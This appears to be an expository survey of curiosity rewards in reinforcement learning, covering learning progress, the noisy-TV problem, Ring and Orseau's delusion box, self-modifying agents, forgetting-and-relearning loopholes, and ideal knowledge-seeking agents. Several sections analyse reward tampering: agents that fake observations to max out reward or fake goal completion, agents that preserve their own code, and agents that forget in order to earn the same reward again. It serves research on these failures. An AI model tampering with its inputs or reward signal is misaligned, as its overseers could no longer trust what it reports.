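Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner applied the idea to robots. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, pushes a robot towards situations where its learning progress is greatest. A robot rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, which makes it hard to compare an old error with a new one. Methods in this tradition divide the possible situations into regions and estimate progress for each region (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025, *MAGELLAN*).

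Learning progress can also mean better compression. Schmidhuber (2010) treats the world model as a compressor of everything the agent has done and seen, and rewards the agent for improving it. A thousand cipher pictures take 8,000 bits to store until the agent finds the seed, after which 16 bits and a short program reproduce them all. A thousand television pictures stay at 8,000 bits, and so do a thousand pages of the book, because no rule connects them. Compression progress therefore gives no reward for new pages, but information gain does. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) compares compression progress to the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea of accommodation, in which a child adapts an old way of understanding to fit something new.

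### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues presented a recent version, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, citing evidence that people follow their learning progress too. It works like this:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a.
2. The method takes the logarithm of the prediction's mean squared error, and calls this ε.
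3. A second network, the error model g, predicts from o and a what that logarithm would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. It learns this from a short queue of recent errors, 100 of them in the maze experiments.
4. The reward is r = g(o, a) − ε.
5. At regular intervals, both networks train on the latest data.

On the screen that turns all black or all white depending on a coin toss, the dynamics model soon predicts 0.5 for every pixel. Each toss then gives a mean squared error of 0.25, the error model learns to predict this error, and the reward is zero. For a television whose pictures vary in difficulty, the reward is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but averages zero.

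Aleatoric Mapping Agents also subtract a predicted error, but they reward errors larger than predicted, while LPM rewards errors smaller than the old model's. This difference matters in the corridor of puzzle boxes, where the variance-subtracting reward eventually falls to zero. Under LPM, the first press on a new box also earns no reward, but the second does because the model now predicts the movement while the error model still predicts the old error. Similarly, with the book, the agent earns the reward when it rereads a page.

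Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error earns as much reward as halving a large one. An agent that is already nearly right about the lamp could therefore keep earning reward by making its prediction slightly more exact.

Hou and colleagues prove a link to information gain. They assume that the probability of the data D depends on the model's weights θ only through the mean squared error:

log p(D | θ) = −c·log MSE(θ) + constant

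The theorem's reward is the average log error under the agent's old beliefs minus the log error of the best-fitting model. Multiplying by c and substituting the assumption gives

c·r = log p(D | best θ) − (average of log p(D | θ) under the old beliefs)

The information gain, in the same notation, is

gain = (average of log p(D | θ) under the new beliefs) − log p(D)

The best fit is at least as good as the average fit under the new beliefs, and log p(D) is at least as large as the average fit under the old beliefs, so r ≥ gain / c. For n independent observations with normally distributed errors, c is n/2. Hou and colleagues show that the reward is zero when the gain is zero, and that the converse holds under a further condition on the likelihood.

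Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality proves only that a small reward implies a small gain. A large reward can come with a small gain, so one observation may earn a larger reward than another but teach the agent less. The theorem also averages over all the models the agent might have believed in, whereas in practice the error model averages over one network's recent errors. They acknowledge that it is difficult to say how well the result holds without the assumption of independent, normally distributed errors.

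A simpler design would save a copy of the old dynamics model and run it on the same observation. Hou and colleagues reject this because a single old model may happen to predict the observation better than the new one, making the reward negative even though the agent gained information. However, since both models would predict the same television picture, most of its noise would cancel at once instead of averaging out over many steps.

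### Results with and without noise

In the test with handwritten digits, LPM gave similar rewards for the fixed and the random transitions from the start, and both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The rewards of an Aleatoric Mapping Agent took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then, they differed between the two kinds of transition, and Hou and colleagues conclude that an agent would have preferred the random ones for a while.

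They next measured exploration in a 3-D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states, over ten runs and without any task reward. LPM visited more states than any other method in both noisy versions, with 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. Without noise, an episodic method that measures novelty by temporal distance visited the most, 1,276. Hou and colleagues write that LPM had the highest coverage in all three versions, but the overall average they report for it, 1,347.6, implies about 1,269 in the noise-free maze, which is close enough to call a tie.

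The Mountain Car results show more clearly what the method costs. These are the shares of the 100 bins of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Temporal distance (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
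| Distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM ranked first with noise but fifth of seven without it. Its lead over the ensemble under noise is uncertain because LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the five runs. Averaged equally over the two versions, coverage was higher with the ensemble (76.1%) than with LPM (71.8%).

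It makes sense that learning progress does worse in a world without noise, where the agent can learn to correct almost every error. The error itself is then a good guide, while the fall in error is smaller and harder to measure. In Lava Crossing, a small grid world where careless exploration is fatal, LPM did about as well as the surprise-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and both clearly beat the other methods.

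On Atari games with and without a noisy action, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and left its score in *Ms. Pac-Man* almost unchanged. EME scored highest in *Space Invaders* without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise. These games give points often, so they mainly test whether curiosity interferes with play, rather than whether it helps an agent find distant rewards.

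*Montezuma's Revenge* is a better test of distant rewards. LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million to reach a similar score. LPM's intrinsic reward shrank as the agent finished exploring the rooms it knew, then jumped when the agent entered a new region at around 20 million steps. Under the formula, first seeing a new room should lower the agent's reward if the prediction error there is higher than the error model's estimate. The jump therefore probably came from predictions improving quickly just after the agent arrived.

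### Progress at skills, and plateaus

An agent can also measure progress in what it can do instead of what it can predict. MAGELLAN, the method of Gaven and colleagues, does this for a language model that learns to follow instructions in a text world called Little-Zoo. A goal combines an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a set of objects. The agent gets an ordinary reward of 1 for success. Learning progress only determines which goal it practises next:

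progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_past(g) |

C(g) is the estimated probability of succeeding at goal g. Learning progress is the absolute change in C(g), so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. Practising each of the 25,000 goals often enough to measure progress would take too long. MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to estimate C from the text of the goal, so success at growing one plant raises the estimate for similar plants.

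The training goals were deliberately unbalanced. About 80% were impossible because a necessary object was missing, 16% needed only grasping, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goals. No other method did so without help from experts. A method that tracked progress separately for each goal and one that chose goals at random each mastered only some of the categories.

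A method that used goal groups drawn up by experts still learned faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had shown the agent which goals to avoid by putting all the impossible ones in one group. The groups helped most when progress stalled. At one point the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else, so every estimate of its progress was zero and it had to search at random. A random goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about a carnivore, but the chance is 1 in 5 if the agent first picks one of the five groups at random.

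An agent that is making no progress on a skill cannot tell whether it has yet to start learning the skill or will never learn it. Gaven and colleagues point out that methods that reward learning progress use past progress as a stand-in for future progress, which the agent cannot measure. Their experiments used a small language model with 248 million parameters, and they advise against applying the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

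### Noisy estimates and trivial progress

Using the absolute value of learning progress can bring back the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent succeeds at a goal half the time and is not improving. If it compares its success rate over the last 100 attempts with its rate over the 100 before that, the two will differ by about 5.6 percentage points on average, by chance. A goal at which it always fails or always succeeds shows no difference. An agent with the goal of predicting coin tosses would therefore keep measuring progress at it. Dropping the absolute value makes these chance differences cancel over time, but then the agent no longer detects what it has forgotten.

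Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, saw learning progress fail in practice. One language model predicted what would happen in a text world of plants and animals, using a list of hypotheses in its prompt. A second language model revised the hypotheses after seeing new evidence. A separate agent collected the evidence, and the researchers compared several rewards for it. They scored each by how far the hypotheses improved predictions over the whole run, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than having no hypotheses:

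| How the agent collected evidence | Moving onto an object | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Surprise | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress on each event | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress on each type of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The agent rewarded for progress on individual events mostly collected the simplest events, which were moving onto objects. Its hypotheses then explained little else, and they made predictions about growing plants slightly worse than having no hypotheses. Levy and colleagues say that measuring progress on single events often gives noisy estimates. The agent recovered when they averaged progress over six types of event, but people who already knew how the world worked had defined those types by hand.

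Rewarding surprise worked best partly because of how events are described in this environment. The sentence for growing a big herbivore is longer than the one for moving to it, and therefore harder for a language model to predict, so rewarding surprise led the agent to the more complicated events. Levy and colleagues do not expect surprise to track the complexity of events this well in more complex environments.

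### Measuring progress without retraining

Training a model after every observation to see whether it improves takes a lot of computation. A language model or similar network can make better predictions as its context grows, without changing its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues use this to measure learning progress. The network predicts the rest of a sequence twice, once with an observation in its context and once with that observation masked, and the reward is how much the observation improves the prediction.

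They tested this on three tasks in which the agent chooses a series of experiments: sampling an unknown surface, breaking a colour code in the game Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones. Without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as rewarding learning progress in Mastermind. With noise, agents trained on surprise did worse than agents acting at random in all three tasks. On the unknown surface, agents rewarded for progress did about as well as agents trained directly on the final test, whether progress was measured on later observations or on the one just made. However, the network had already trained on many worlds of the same kind, so it had learned the general form of their rules beforehand.

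In tasks like these, where each result depends only on the chosen experiment and the hidden rules, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that information gain is, on average, at least as large as progress on later observations and at most as large as progress on the observation just made. For a page of the book that the agent never rereads, progress on later observations is 0 bits, while information gain and progress on the page itself are both 8 bits.

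The relation breaks down when each observation depends on the one before. Seeing where a ball is now helps predict where it will be a moment later, so the observation earns a reward even if the agent already knows exactly how balls move. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions matches information gain in every environment of this kind. Amayuelas and colleagues add that what the network learns this way disappears once the observations leave its context.

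## Delusion boxes and surprise that the agent makes for itself

In most of the experiments so far, the noise was already in the environment, usually because researchers had put it there. A curious agent can also make things hard to predict through its own actions. A designer can leave televisions out of the training environment, but it is much harder to leave out everything an agent could use to make its surroundings unpredictable.

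### Firing at walls

A surprise-driven agent in a maze created its own surprise by repeatedly firing a gadget that marked the walls. Its task was to find a valuable item, and marking the walls did not help. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that earlier researchers had included the gadget in every task as a standard setting, and that agents with no use for it could ignore it. They compare this agent's persistent marking to procrastination.

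The agent carries the gadget and can use it on any wall. The marks are not random, so the reward would run out if the agent's model ever learned to predict them.

Removing the gadget would have solved the problem in the maze, because the task did not require it. This is rarely possible with a robot, because the hand it needs to open a door can also scatter a box of screws.

### The delusion box

An agent could also leave the world alone and tamper with its own view of it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device between the world and the agent's sensors, which they call a delusion box. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a small program d. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

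o = d(oᵉ)

At first, the program in the delusion box passes the agent's inputs through unchanged. The agent could replace it with one that always outputs a black screen, or one that alters only the score in the corner of the picture. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau ask what four agents would do with the delusion box. All four resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computer program as a possible description of its world and rules out those that contradict what it has seen. Each program q starts with a weight ρ(q), and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs still consistent with the history h. No real computer could run such an agent, but it shows what an agent with each goal would do if its intelligence were not a limit.

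| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal contained in its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by what it observes, as soon as possible | Fakes the observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces a sequence that it can predict |
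| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can by some future date | Does not use it consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

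P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the world gives an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches when it is two-thirds sure. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) simulated a similar choice in a small grid world, where an agent searched for a tile that dispenses reward. When a tile that would let it modify itself came within its planning range of six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight there. From then on, every observation carried the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

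A curious agent calculates its intrinsic reward itself instead of reading it off the screen, so it can't use the delusion box as directly. It has to make the box show something that scores well on its reward formula.

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If the goal takes three faked observations with the box or ten steps without it, the agent tries the box as soon as P, the probability it assigns to the box working, exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%. An agent playing the game NetHack found a similar shortcut by making its character hallucinate the figure it was supposed to find.

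Each time the prediction-seeking agent makes a wrong prediction, it rules out at least half of the remaining weight of possible worlds, so it makes at most about log₂(1/ρ) mistakes before it has learned something of weight ρ. Suppose that all the possible worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1/1,024, while the true world alone has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent can work out that it has a box after about 10 mistakes, but learning everything else could take up to 1,000. It avoids most of those mistakes by programming the box to show a black screen and then predicting black.

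The same numbers give the opposite result for the knowledge-seeking agent, which aims to make ρ(h) as small as possible. The agent wrote the program in the box, and every possible world that contains a box would run it identically. The output therefore can't rule out any of those worlds, so ρ(h) stays at 1/1,024 or more. The agent can learn at most 10 bits from the box, but could learn up to 1,000 from the world outside.

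Ring and Orseau call these "arguments" rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns an agent that already knows which world it is in and chooses the observations that would rule out the most alternatives for someone who didn't know. They expect a knowledge-seeker that is still learning to eventually behave the same way. They conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

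### When a knowledge-seeker would use the box

Orseau gave the intuition in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Rewards are easy to fake, but an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because "it already knows what it would introduce". Information theory supports this for a fixed program, which can preserve or destroy the information in its input but can't add any:

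H(d(oᵉ)) ≤ H(oᵉ)

A fixed program in the box can't add information to the television's 8-bit pictures as they pass through. One that swaps their colours keeps all 8 bits, and one that paints them black leaves 0.

The argument assumes that an agent always knows what its own program will output. AIXI does, because it has unlimited computing power. An agent whose world model is a neural network could write a program that works like the cipher, pick a seed, and be unable to predict the pictures even though it chose everything that determines them. Under a surprise reward, it would then get 8 bits per press from a device it had built. The wall-firing agent was in much the same position with the marks it made.

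The argument also depends on the world being deterministic. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the real world if the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability. Suppose the box can do this, and each observation is one of 256 pictures. The agent considers only deterministic programs, so it treats each picture as evidence about which program is running the world. Every picture rules out about 255/256 of the remaining weight, which counts as 8 bits of knowledge. After 125 pictures, the agent has collected 1,000 bits, as many as it could have gained from the whole true world, and the box can keep producing more pictures.

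Orseau concedes this in the same interview. He says the 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever" and accepts that one could call this self-delusion. He was by then finishing a replacement. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) reward information gain instead and show that their agent does not treat noise as information.

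A box that holds a rich simulated world is a harder case. If someone other than the agent wrote the simulation, and it contains puzzle boxes with unknown rules, working out one of those rules gives 4 bits of information gain, the same as for a puzzle box on the table. The simulation runs on a real computer, so the agent is learning a true fact about the world, and the formula gives no extra weight to facts from outside the computer. An agent in a small house with a large video game could reasonably spend its life in the game.

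An ideal knowledge-seeker would gain nothing by watching a simulation it wrote itself, but a limited agent would learn something, as people regularly do from simulations they have written. An engineer who simulates a bridge in high wind finds out things that were implicit in the equations but that nobody could have listed. However, the agent could just as well invent a world of coloured blobs with arbitrary rules and study it forever. The bridge simulation is worthwhile because real bridges exist, and neither surprise nor information gain takes that into account.

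### Agents that can change their own code

Ring and Orseau next allow the environment to read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so its only remaining risk is losing the ability to keep the box on. They argue that, in a simple version of this situation, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch the world to protect its code, but watching leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, which it needs to keep learning, but it still has to explore because survival alone teaches it nothing.

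The companion paper by Orseau and Ring (2011), *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, covers agents that can rewrite themselves in a world that can read their code but not change it. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, one action brings more reward than any other but leaves the agent able to perform only a default action afterward. An agent that maximizes its utility takes the high-reward action despite this restriction.

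A curious agent could lose little by accepting the gambit. If the default action is to press the television's button, an agent rewarded for surprise would have done that anyway. An agent rewarded for information gain would refuse this version, but it could accept if the default action turned the pages of an endless book and the change left its model able to memorize them.

A much smaller modification would bring back almost any curiosity reward. The agent could erase what it has learned.

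### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose an agent receives its learning progress as a reward, but the designer sets the reward to zero whenever progress is negative. Working out the puzzle box's rule earns 4 bits. If the agent then forgets the rule, it loses nothing, and learning it again earns another 4 bits. With γ = 0.99 and one step for each half of the cycle, repeating this forever yields

4 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 201 bits

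compared with 4 bits for learning the rule once and remembering it. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes this loophole and closes it by counting losses as well as gains, always on the same fixed test. If L₀ is the error on the test at the start and Lₙ the error after n updates, the total reward is

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ

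The intermediate errors cancel, so only the overall improvement counts. Even with discounting, the agent gains nothing by forgetting the rule and relearning it, because it would lose 4 bits now and get back only 3.96 a step later.

Schmidhuber's version of the reward comes close to using a fixed test. *Driven by Compression Progress* requires testing the old and new compressors on the same data, which is everything the agent has observed so far. Forgetting then lowers the reward, provided the formula counts losses. But unlike a fixed test, this history depends partly on the agent's actions.

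Agents can exploit other curiosity rewards in the same way. Information gain is never negative, so the formula can't penalize an agent for losing knowledge. An ideal Bayesian agent never forgets, but a neural network can overwrite what it learned before when it trains on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, observed the effect on the reward. The Atari game *James Bond* always begins with the same screen. The reward that an agent trained with random network distillation got for seeing that screen kept rising during training, although it should soon have fallen to almost nothing. As the agent got better at the game, it survived longer and saw more of the later scenes between one start and the next, and its network forgot the first screen.

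The same effect appeared in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent moved at random. The reward at the starting position fell over time, as it should, when every episode lasted 200 steps, but it rose when episodes gradually got longer. An agent that moves at random can't be forgetting on purpose, so the forgetting was entirely a side effect of training.

Even slight forgetting can ruin exploration. In another test, Hwang and colleagues gave an agent a count bonus in a series of connected rooms and shrank every count by a small percentage at each iteration. The agent reached an average score of 0.6 within 10 million steps without this decay, but scored close to zero with a decay of 0.1%. At that rate, the count for a place the agent has stopped visiting halves about every 700 iterations, so the bonus soon treats old rooms as new.

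*Never Forget* (2019), a study of another curiosity method, reports the same problem in an agent that used the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and received no external reward. The agent returned to paths it had already explored after its curiosity reward for them suddenly increased.

Renewed interest in something the agent has forgotten can be useful when that thing matters. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that, like MAGELLAN, chose which skills to practise by its learning progress and went back to those it was forgetting. The researchers could not trigger forgetting at will, so they also simulated a temporary sensor failure to test the recovery.

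None of these experiments shows an agent forgetting in order to relearn, but some evidence suggests that the cycle is possible. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an agent on one maze until it succeeded 80% of the time, then switched it to an empty room until its success rate in the maze fell to 10% or less. The agent reliably forgot and relearned the maze over repeated cycles. The researchers set this schedule, but an agent that could choose where to train, and was rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses, would have an incentive to follow the same schedule itself. It wouldn't need to edit its own code, since spending long enough somewhere else would make it forget.

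The agent might not notice that it had lost part of its memory. Orseau and Ring show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that an environment can repeatedly cut off part of an agent's memory and leave a history that looks genuine to the agent. An agent can detect a false memory if the memory contains an action the agent would never have taken, but the shortened history contains no such action.

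### The dark room

An agent rewarded for predictable observations has the opposite problem. In the room of five devices, it would ignore the television and switch on the lamp forever, or simply sit in the dark. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives this as Schmidhuber's reason for rewarding improvements in compression instead of compression itself, which an agent could get by staying still in front of a uniformly dark scene. Critics have raised the same objection, known as the dark-room problem, to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep surprise low. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects, so an animal that expects regular meals would find a dark, empty room more and more surprising. This protects an artificial agent only if its model contains such expectations and sitting in the dark doesn't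 train them away. The agent's surroundings also matter, since an agent in a room with a leaking roof may have to learn to repair the roof to keep the room predictable.

### Rewards that an agent can't manufacture

An agent that can control its observations, its predictions or its record of the past may be able to produce a curiosity reward without learning anything about the world outside. The table shows which methods would work for each reward:

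| Reward | A box running the agent's own program | A box with a random source of known odds | Forgetting and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Only if its model can't predict the output | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty | Yes, while the program produces new images | Yes, while new images appear | Yes |
| Information gain | Only if it can't work out the output beforehand | No | Yes |
| Learning progress, ignoring losses | Only if its model has to learn to predict the output | No | Yes |
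| Learning progress on a fixed test, counting losses | No | No | No |

One way to stop an agent from faking its success is to define success by the state of the world instead of by what the agent sees. Hibbard illustrates this with a world that has three switches. The agent sees two of them and earns utility for matching the third, which it never sees. It can overwrite both of its observations, but that would not move the third switch and would hide evidence the agent needs. The switches normally follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of an unexpected flip at each step, so after 70 steps of faked observations the agent has about an even chance of having missed a flip.

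The agent first has to learn how the switches work, and Hibbard suggests the knowledge-seeker's utility could guide it while it learns. But his method can't easily replace that utility, because the method depends on a particular fact that the agent has to get right, and a curious agent is supposed to look for facts nobody has specified.

A fixed test likewise measures improvement reliably only if the agent can't tamper with it. If the test is a sample of a larger set of questions, the total reward can overstate the true improvement. When the error on the sample is always within Δ of the error on the full set, the overstatement is at most 2Δ, because the first and last measurements can each be off by Δ. The designer also has to decide what goes on the test. If all the questions are about the lamp and the television, an agent that works out the puzzle box gets no reward for it.

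## Whether a more capable agent stops seeking noise

Most of the agents so far were small programs, and it is natural to think that a cleverer agent would not sit in front of a television forever. The argument has three steps:

1. A more capable agent builds a better model of the world.
2. A better model lets the agent tell noise from structure that it has yet to learn.
3. Once the agent can tell the difference, it leaves the noise alone.

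The first step is close to a definition of capability, and the second is right up to a point that depends on computing power. The third step doesn't follow, because recognizing noise doesn't make an agent stop seeking it. An agent rewarded for surprise keeps pressing the television's button even if its model already treats the pictures as random. Recognizing noise can even strengthen the incentive to stay, since the reward from noise never runs out.

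The third step holds only if the reward already discounts noise. We can check this by imagining agents with unlimited intelligence that differ only in their reward.

### Two ideal agents

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) developed the knowledge-seeker from the previous section into an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Later authors call it the entropy-seeking agent. In 2013, Orseau and colleagues replaced it with the information-seeking agent. Both agents, like AIXI, have unlimited computing power.

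Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define the two side by side. Let ν be a hypothesis about the world, and w(ν) the probability that the agent currently gives it. Let e be everything the agent will observe from now until the end of its life, and ν(e) the probability of e if ν is true and the agent follows a certain policy. The agent's own prediction is a weighted average:

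ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e)

The entropy-seeking agent picks the policy with the highest value of

V_H = −Σ_e ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

and the information-seeking agent picks the policy with the highest value of

V_I = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_e ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

V_H is the surprise the agent expects over its whole life, and V_I is the information gain it expects. As with a single observation, the two differ by the noise:

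V_H = V_I + Σ_ν w(ν) H(ν)

H(ν) is the entropy of the observations in a world where ν is true. If the agent's life lasts 100 presses and it spends them all on one device, the values are:

| Device | V_H | V_I |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Television | 800 bits | 0 bits |
| Puzzle box | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Cipher | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Book | 800 bits | 800 bits, if the hypotheses list the symbol on every page |

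Both agents can break the cipher, so they value it at only the 16 bits of its seed. The entropy-seeker values the television at 800 bits, no matter how intelligent the agent is.

Orseau proved that his agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" under certain rules for how far ahead it looks. Leike and Hutter state that, for both agents, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best possible value in every deterministic world that a program could generate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such worlds have no noise term, so V_H and V_I coincide there. Aslanides states that the information-seeker's guarantee also holds in random worlds. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

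These proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and they don't establish how long convergence takes. They also measure success by the agent's own value. In a room with a television, the best policy by V_H is to watch it, so an entropy-seeker that watches it for life counts as optimal.

Leike and Hutter describe another way the entropy-seeker can fail, in which the randomness lies in whether the world continues. Two worlds are equally likely. Action A ends either world with probability 0.9, and otherwise shows a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other. Action B ends either world with probability 0.5, and otherwise shows a 0 in both. If the agent computes V_H from the observation probabilities without rescaling them, A scores 0.43 bits and B scores 0.5, so the agent chooses B and learns nothing about which world it is in. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes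 this case, because A then scores 1 bit and B scores 0. It doesn't fix the television problem, because the television's probabilities already add up to 1.

### Hooked on noise

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested small versions of these agents in AIXIjs, their software for simulating AIXI and its relatives. The agents used the same kinds of model and the same planner, and differed only in what they valued. One was information-seeking and the other two were entropy-seeking. The "Shannon" agent values an observation at −log ξ, as above, and the "Square" agent values it at −ξ, which is also higher for improbable observations but has an upper limit.

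In the "Hooked on noise" demonstration, the agents start in a 10 × 10 grid next to a tile that shows random observations. Aslanides gave the tile so many possible observations that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. Both entropy-seekers stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. The information-seeker ignored it and explored normally.

The researchers built that grid as a trap. A second experiment used an ordinary one, where the only randomness came from a tile that dispensed a reward 75% of the time. Aslanides ran it with two kinds of model. In the simpler one, the agent knew the whole maze and had only to find the dispenser. In the other, it had to learn about every tile separately. These are the shares of the grid that the agents had visited after 200 steps, with standard deviations over 50 runs:

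| Agent | Only the dispenser's place unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking (Square) | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon) | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

With the simpler model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The information-seeker then wanders at random and reaches a few more tiles. The entropy-seekers stay on the dispenser because it is the only thing in the grid they cannot predict.

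This result counts against the idea that a more capable agent would stop seeking noise. The entropy-seeking agents explored reasonably well at first, because unexplored places were also surprising, but they settled on the noise once they had learned everything else. A more capable agent would learn everything else sooner, which suggests it would also settle on the noise sooner.

The Shannon agent did poorly in the right-hand column for a different reason. Its planner requires a maximum value for observations, but −log ξ has no maximum, so Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily. He suggests that the agent chased less and less probable events, such as a dispenser appearing on a tile it had already found empty many times.

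The entropy-seekers also collected more reward from the dispenser than an agent that was trying to collect it. Reward and noise came from the same tile, so agents that sought the noise also found the reward, much as surprise and points go together in many Atari games. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. Giving its planner 2,000 simulated futures per step instead of 600 made little difference.

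### More computing power and longer ciphers

No real agent has unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate both ideal agents as closely as one likes if it runs long enough, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough.

The second step of the argument also matters for a limited agent. The cipher's output is pseudo-random, meaning it follows from a short seed but looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. More computing power makes the cipher a puzzle the agent can solve, but it doesn't make the television's noise any more predictable.

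But each extra bit in the seed doubles the search. These are the times needed to try every seed:

| Seed length | A million seeds per second | A billion seeds per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.07 seconds | 0.00007 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1.2 hours | 4.3 seconds |
| 48 bits | 8.9 years | 3.3 days |
| 128 bits | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²² years |

An agent a thousand times faster can find seeds only about 10 bits longer by trying every possibility. Some generators have weaknesses that allow shortcuts, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them. Cryptographers believe some generators have no such weaknesses, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every agent with limited computing power will meet sequences that it cannot distinguish from noise, even though they have a simple cause.

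A construction that Leike and Hutter use in a proof about Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction behind AIXI, leads to a similar conclusion without cryptography. For any predictor that a computer can run, it produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Each symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the symbol that comes more than a 50% chance, so its surprise is at least 1 bit at every step. The sequence is not random, though, because a short program containing a copy of the predictor generates it.

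A television that ran a copy of the agent's own model could surprise the agent indefinitely in this way. A larger agent that could simulate the first would find the pictures easy to predict, but a television that ran a copy of the larger agent's model could surprise it in the same way.

An agent can show that a sequence follows a rule by finding the rule, but it generally cannot show that no rule exists, so it has to decide when to stop looking.

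### When to give up

Suppose the agent thinks a series of pictures is equally likely to be random or to come from a cipher with a 16-bit seed. After it tries 60,000 of the 65,536 possible seeds without success, its belief that the pictures come from the cipher falls from 50% to about 8%. But the chance that the next seed is the right one rises from 1 in 131,072 to 1 in 71,072, because so few seeds remain.

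So if the search was worth starting, it is worth finishing, as long as the effort of each try and the value of the seed have not changed. A search of all the seeds succeeds half the time and takes 49,152 tries on average, because it stops early when it succeeds. The search is therefore worth starting if the seed is worth more to the agent than about 98,000 tries.

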